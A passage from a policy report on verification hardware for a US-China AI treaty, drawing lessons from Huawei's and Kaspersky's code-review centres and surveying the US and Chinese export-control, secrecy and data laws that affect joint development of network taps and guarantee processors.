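The reviews could not resolve two of the main objections. Antivirus software changes constantly, and the security researcher Chris Wysopal told the Associated Press (*Kaspersky Lab to open anti-virus software*, 2017) that a review shows only how it works at one moment. Russia might also force the company to hand over information, according to a US intelligence memo discussed in Schneier's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs*. Schneier adds that the United States can compel American companies too, so foreigners using closed software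 such as Windows have a similar reason to worry. The centres did not yet exist when the 2017 order was issued, so it cannot have rested on anything found in them. The order was a political judgement about Russia, though a reasonable one about software that a foreign company can update at any time.

### The American disclosure law

A vendor that opens its code to one government may worry another. Fortune (2017) reported that Russia was asking Western companies, including IBM, Cisco and SAP, for access to their code. American officials feared that experts who were supposedly checking for backdoors could also look for flaws to use against the US military, which might have the same products.

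In 2018 Congress barred the Defense Department from buying many kinds of technology unless the supplier discloses whether it has let foreign governments review its code. The department took more than six years to propose detailed rules (Crowell & Moring, *Six Years in the Making, DoD Releases Proposed Rule*, 2024). Steptoe explains that the proposal goes well beyond the law. Companies would have to report reviews by foreign individuals as well as governments, along with any promises to allow a review, going back to August 2013.

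Huawei's centre suggests that the fear is justified. If 38 people with access to the code could help uncover hundreds of problems in a year, a hostile team could do the same and report none. This is another reason to put verification functions in a separate processor. Chinese reviewers who read the firmware of an Nvidia chip might find ways to attack American military computers that use the same chip. If they read the firmware of a processor made only for treaty verification, the damage would mostly be limited to the treaty.

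No AI chip company seems to have publicly offered in 2025 or 2026 to let China or another foreign government read its firmware. During the H20 dispute, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he hoped the company's answers to the Chinese government would be sufficient (Fortune, 2025). *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* cites a Wall Street Journal report that China required a security review of Nvidia's processors and encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips in the meantime. Letting China read the firmware might have answered some technical questions, but China would still have wanted to support its own chipmakers.

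### Requirements for verification hardware

If an American company makes a network tap for Chinese data centres and lets Chinese engineers review it, the engineers should be able to rebuild the firmware from the complete source code before anyone installs the tap. Britain spent years trying to establish what was in equipment already in its networks. A treaty could instead allow installation only if the rebuilt firmware matches the firmware supplied with the tap.

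The reviewers would also need the chip's layout and the right to take units from the data centre's racks and destroy them. Even an honest supplier can send samples late. In 2020 the hardware arrived late for six of the British centre's nine requests, though the board did not think this had harmed the centre's work. If the manufacturer later changed a component, the reviewers would have to examine the hardware again.

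Every update would need a review too. After the British centre found serious flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment in 2019, Huawei fixed them but added a command that could turn off other protections. A verification device could reject any update that the reviewers had not signed, much as the guarantee processor in flexHEG requires signatures from several states. Requiring these signatures would also make it harder for a government to force the manufacturer to add a backdoor later. A tap that only hashes traffic should rarely need changing, so its updates could wait weeks for approval, unlike antivirus updates, which must keep up with new viruses every day.

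Urgent repairs would be harder to handle. The two governments could agree to switch off a faulty tap while reviewers checked the new code, but they would need another way to monitor the data centre in the meantime. Some repairs would also require new hardware. In 2017 the NCSC identified an ageing operating system in Huawei's equipment as a problem, and a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed attention at the start of 2021.

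The number of versions would determine how many reviewers the centre needed. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same Huawei 5G base station, and the British review centre had to analyse each one. If a treaty used three kinds of device, each in five versions with monthly updates, reviewers would have to check 180 builds a year. The British centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. With one version of each device and quarterly updates, reviewers would have to check only 12 builds a year. The treaty should therefore limit the number of versions, even if this made the devices less convenient for some data centres.

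The centre would also need protection from political disputes. American sanctions applied to HCSEC because Huawei owned it, and they delayed some of its testing tools and equipment. Its staff had to move to a separate company in November 2020 to keep working. A contractual problem that year also restricted the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC reviewed. Negotiators could prevent similar problems by exempting the centre's equipment from sanctions and giving the reviewers an explicit right to choose what they examine.

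The two governments would have to agree on who learned of a flaw first. The British centre normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to threaten the whole country, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details so that Britain could prepare, and it did so in 2019. A treaty centre should not be allowed to delay disclosure in this way.

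British reviewers wanted Huawei to fix every flaw because British networks depended on the equipment. Chinese reviewers, however, might keep quiet about a flaw that let China send false records, so the inspector would need its own team at the centre, with the same access as theirs.

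## What export-control and secrecy law allows

US and Chinese laws make some ways of sharing a design much easier than others. An American company could break US law by letting Chinese engineers read its firmware at a review centre, even if it sent nothing to China, because showing technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. China also restricts what its engineers may tell foreigners.

Suppose a US nonprofit has designed a guarantee processor and wants to publish the circuit files, hold a private design review with a Chinese university, employ a Chinese engineer, ship a prototype to Beijing, and have the processor made or tested there. The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes. Whether the nonprofit needs a licence depends on what it sends, where, to whom and for what purpose.

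| Act | Main US rule | Would it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the circuit files | Exclusion for published information | No, if they are unclassified |
| Hold a private review with a Chinese university | Technology exports and the Entity List | Probably, unless the nonprofit intends to publish |
| Employ a Chinese engineer in the United States | Deemed exports | Usually not |
| Ship a prototype to Beijing | Encryption and AI chip rules | Perhaps not for the processor alone; yes with an advanced AI chip |
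| Make or test the processor in China | Technology exports and the Entity List | Not for public files alone; probably for unpublished know-how |

### What the processor does

US encryption controls cover products that keep data secret, but not products that only sign messages or check that nobody has altered them. A network tap that hashes traffic and signs its reports may therefore fall outside these controls, while a guarantee processor that encrypts model weights probably would not. Signing reports without encrypting them would make a device easier to export and help the host see what leaves the building.

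Some parts could need a licence even if they contain no cryptography. The US control list includes equipment specially designed to suppress radio emissions that could reveal information, which might cover the shielding around Cankaya's sealed room.

Export rules for AI chips depend on a speed score called total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800. A guarantee processor that only had to keep up with one of a Blackwell chip's 192 units would score a few hundred at most, well below the lowest limit of 1,600.

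### Publishing a file and sharing it privately

Posting the circuit files on a public website is legally the simplest of the five acts. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology is "published", and therefore outside the regulations, once the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. eCFR's *Published*, the government's online text, still included this exclusion in August 2026. For the exclusion to cover encryption source code that uses non-standard cryptography, the developer must also email the code's web address to the Commerce Department and the NSA.

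The nonprofit would probably need a licence to send the same files privately to the Chinese university, for example by email under a non-disclosure agreement. If it later posted the files online, anyone could then legally send them to Beijing, but posting them would not make an earlier unlicensed email legal.

Authors may share an unpublished design with foreign co-authors, reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. This would allow some private reviews, but not of encryption source code, which must be public first.

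A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The exclusion does not cover controlled information supplied for the research, such as a confidential Nvidia specification.

The exclusion also ends if the researchers decide to keep a result secret. Suppose Chinese reviewers find a flaw, and the nonprofit redesigns the circuit but withholds the new files until it has replaced the installed devices. It might need a licence to show those files to the reviewers who found the flaw. The regulations allow reviews to protect a sponsor's proprietary information and brief delays to protect patents, but BIS does not list security repairs among the permitted reasons.

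An American engineer who explains an unpublished manufacturing method to a Chinese colleague in conversation is also releasing technology, even if every circuit file is public. The nonprofit could avoid this by discussing the design at a conference open to anyone interested and publishing its answers.

Showing a design to the whole world is therefore legally easier than showing it only to China. This helps open projects such as flexHEG, and designs like Cankaya's in which each side builds its own processor to public rules. But it also complicates the arrangement many engineers would prefer, in which the two sides publish most of a design but tell only each other about unfixed flaws.

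### The Entity List and the IEEE

Whether the nonprofit needs a licence also depends on which university is receiving the items. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all items covered by the US regulations, including many that other buyers can receive without one. It has included Beihang University in Beijing, and the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. The regulations don't cover published files, so the nonprofit could send them even to a listed university.

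Organisations may still be afraid to do what the law allows. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Later that month the IEEE, a US-based engineering association, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and the IEEE lifted the limits within days, after the department had clarified the rules. The regulations had contained the exclusion for drafts sent to foreign reviewers since 2016. A small nonprofit with fewer lawyers than the IEEE might cancel its design review even if the law allowed it.

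American companies had similar doubts about sitting on standards committees with Huawei. The Commerce Department first relaxed the rules for this work in 2020, and in July 2024 it adopted a broader exemption. According to BIS, engineers may now exchange certain technology, including much cryptography, to develop a standard they intend to publish. The exemption also covers procedures for testing whether products meet the standard.

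American and Chinese engineers could use this exemption to write a shared specification for a network tap, exchange private drafts and agree on tests, even if some of the Chinese engineers worked for listed companies. The exemption would not let them exchange the more tightly controlled technology for making advanced AI chips.

### People, prototypes and factories

If the nonprofit employs a Chinese engineer in the United States, giving that engineer controlled technology is a deemed export to China, unless the engineer has a green card and so counts as a US person. BIS also allows US companies to share encryption items with foreign employees, contractors and interns for internal work, including developing new products. The nonprofit would have to confirm that it counts as a company for this purpose.

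The rules for advanced AI chips also exempted deemed exports as of June 2026, according to eCFR's *Regional stability*. But a newly hired Chinese engineer would need a licence to work with unpublished technology for gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced factories use. This is another reason to make the guarantee processor with an older manufacturing process. If the engineer took unpublished files to Beijing, that would be an ordinary export, which the exemption for AI chip technology doesn't cover.

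Shipping a prototype is different because the nonprofit is exporting a finished object. Exporters can often ship commercial encryption products under a licence exception once the Commerce Department has classified them. BIS's *License Exception ENC* sets stricter conditions for products designed or customised for government users, which might include a device made for treaty inspectors. The nonprofit could probably use the exception to send a prototype to an unlisted Chinese company, but might need a licence to send one to a Chinese ministry.

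If the prototype included an advanced AI chip, the nonprofit would need a licence no matter who received it. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made licences for certain chips easier to get by having officials consider applications case by case instead of presuming that they would refuse. Congress may reverse some of this by adding the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The Act's temporary ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would probably cover a prototype that contained one.

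Having the processor made in China would be more complicated than sending a factory the published layout. The factory's engineers would ask questions, and answering them with unpublished information could require a licence. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the Entity List since 2020. US citizens and residents face separate limits on helping Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even when the items involved fall outside the export regulations. Using a factory that makes only older chips would cause fewer problems.

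If a prototype were tested in China, Chinese researchers could attack it using the published files, but the Americans might again need a licence to tell them privately how the tamper sensors worked.

### Military rules, classification and patents

Much stricter rules would apply if the processor were a military or intelligence device. The State Department controls such devices under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and its policy is to refuse exports to China. A guarantee processor designed for commercial data centres would probably stay outside ITAR, but a version with an enclosure that the NSA had commissioned for its own equipment might fall under it.

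Hiring would become harder too. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under ITAR, sharing technology with foreign employees counts as exporting it to every country where they have held citizenship or hold permanent residency. The ordinary regulations count only their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Sharing technology with an engineer who had exchanged Chinese citizenship for Canadian would therefore count as an export to both China and Canada under ITAR, but only to Canada under the ordinary regulations. ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research covers only work at accredited US universities and colleges, so the nonprofit could not rely on it.

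The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it, so officials would have difficulty classifying a design that the nonprofit developed without government money or secrets. Since 1985, the government's stated policy has been to use classification when national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, as quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and companies. But an agency can put publication limits in a grant, and a researcher who accepts them loses the fundamental research exclusion. The nonprofit should therefore settle its right to publish before it takes money from DARPA or the NSA.

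A patent application could lead to a secrecy order even on privately funded work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor not to disclose an invention if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. If the nonprofit published its design without applying for a patent, it would not trigger such an order. If it did apply, it would need permission to file abroad in the first six months after applying. China also requires a secrecy review before anyone applies for a foreign patent on an invention made there, so a joint invention might need approval from both governments.

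### New limits on chips and research

Partners who could not take AI chips to Beijing might put them in a third country and let the Chinese team use them remotely. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, makes this harder for large tests. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will use their chips to provide significant computing power to organisations headquartered in China.

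The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s. Lucid's 16-chip testbed would use about 2% of this, so small experiments could continue. A realistic test on several thousand chips would need a licence. Linked data centres count together, so the partners could not avoid the limit by spreading one test across connected buildings.

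The rule also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. This weakens the case for Singapore as a neutral location, at least if an international body owned the chips. Companies based in China also have fewer ways to convince foreign factories that an advanced chip they have designed is not a restricted AI chip. A Chinese team could avoid this problem by using a 28-nanometre process for its guarantee processor.

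The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. It already exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, so verification researchers could ask for an exemption for supervised tests. IFP wants the US government to prepare verification with China while closing gaps in chip controls. These aims are compatible only if officials allow supervised tests under the controls.

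Research funding may become a bigger obstacle than export law. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese scientists collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner in American AI safety papers since 2017. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would have denied federal science grants to researchers who had recently worked with many Chinese institutions. Congress removed this provision from the final law. The science agreement between the American and Chinese governments, renewed in December 2024, covers basic research but excludes critical and emerging technologies. A joint verification project would therefore need another legal basis.

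### Chinese law

A Chinese university taking part in joint development would need its own lawyers. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technology and technical data as well as goods. It applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides controlled items to a foreigner, so describing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Beijing can count as an export. The law itself has no exclusion for published information comparable to the American one, which makes it harder for a Chinese engineer to judge whether posting a design is legal.

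China also keeps a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. In 2020 it added the design of cryptographic chips to the restricted part. If the guarantee processor fell into this category, the university would have to obtain a letter of intent from the commerce authorities before it could negotiate seriously with the nonprofit, and then apply for a licence. The university might therefore need permission to suggest improvements to the Americans' circuits, even though the Americans could publish them.

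The prototype might need a licence to enter China, because the Cryptography Law of 2020 requires one for some encryption products. China also controls exports of fast security chips, so a Chinese company that made the processor might need a licence to send finished units to the United States. The law protects foreign suppliers by forbidding officials from requiring commercial cryptography companies to hand over their source code, though a voluntary review would still be possible.

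Secrecy law is harder to plan around than export controls. China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, lets officials classify scientific and technical information if disclosure might harm national security. The country's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends to documents and data "related to national security and interests", which could include much of what an AI verification team discusses. An American nonprofit can ask the Commerce Department how it classifies a product, but a Chinese engineer who asks whether a whole conversation would be legal is less likely to get a useful answer, and may choose to say very little.

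Test data would be easier to share if it came from an artificial workload. Under China's Data Security Law, organisations need a government assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Rules from March 2024 exempt data produced in academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. Logs from a laboratory running an open-weight model should qualify, but traffic records from a working Chinese data centre might not. A treaty that required such a data centre to report to American inspectors would need clear authority under this law.

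China's rules on software and hardware flaws would affect joint attack tests. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Anyone who finds an unpublished flaw may tell the product's maker but no other foreign organisation. If a Chinese team broke the American nonprofit's processor, it could tell the nonprofit but not the US government or an international test centre. If a Chinese company made the device, it would have to tell the Chinese government of the flaw within two days. The treaty partners could not promise to tell both governments at the same time unless China changed these rules or made an exception.

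### What the governments could change

The quickest American remedy would be a new licence exception, which BIS's *License Exceptions* defines as permission to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence. The Commerce Department could write one for verification devices without Congress. The exception might allow named laboratories to exchange circuit files, unpublished test results and prototypes, while excluding AI chips above a set speed. It would need to cover conversations and information about unrepaired flaws as well as hardware. China would have to grant matching permission for its own laboratories to share as freely.

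An export exception for a single project with a rival would have precedent. Under the rules in eCFR, companies need a licence to send certain aerospace and military parts to Russia, unless the parts are for use on the International Space Station. But the Commerce Department could withdraw an exception as quickly as it wrote one, perhaps during an unrelated trade dispute.

A treaty could offer more lasting protection. The two governments could list the equipment and information that their teams may exchange, and promise not to apply new sanctions to them. Each would still have to change its domestic rules to match. A treaty would come too late to authorise the early research, so negotiators would probably need a temporary agreement first.

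Moving the work to a neutral country would not free it from all US export controls. RISC-V International maintains the open instruction set used by OpenTitan's processor core. In 2019 it announced that it would move from the United States to Switzerland because members worried about future trade restrictions, and it completed the move in 2020. This reassured foreign members that Washington would have less control over the organisation. But the published standard was already outside US export rules, and unpublished American technology stays under those rules wherever it goes. In 2023 members of Congress still called for limits on American work with China on RISC-V.

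A Swiss verification laboratory would face the same problem. If it showed controlled American technology to a visiting Chinese engineer, US law could treat this as an export to China. Some exemptions cover a foreign laboratory's permanent employees, but under one of them BIS presumes a risk if an employee has substantial contacts in China, as someone on loan from a Chinese university would. A device designed in Switzerland could also remain under US control if it contained enough American parts, and for encryption technology any amount is enough. The laboratory would still be useful for meetings, published designs and joint custody of prototypes.

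*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) proposes using Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center to bring technical experts from the two countries together. Because Sandia is a federally funded research centre, its scientists can submit work for the government's usual pre-publication review without losing the fundamental research exclusion. They could therefore prepare open designs with less legal risk than the nonprofit. However, Chinese participants might object to a host that designs American nuclear weapons.

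An international body could hold permissions from both governments and give its American and Chinese staff the same access. US regulations contain a licence exception for equipment that the IAEA needs for nuclear inspections, which would be a good model for the exception a new AI agency would need from the start. Without one, the agency might find it harder than a private company to obtain the devices it was supposed to inspect, because US encryption rules count international governmental organisations as government users.
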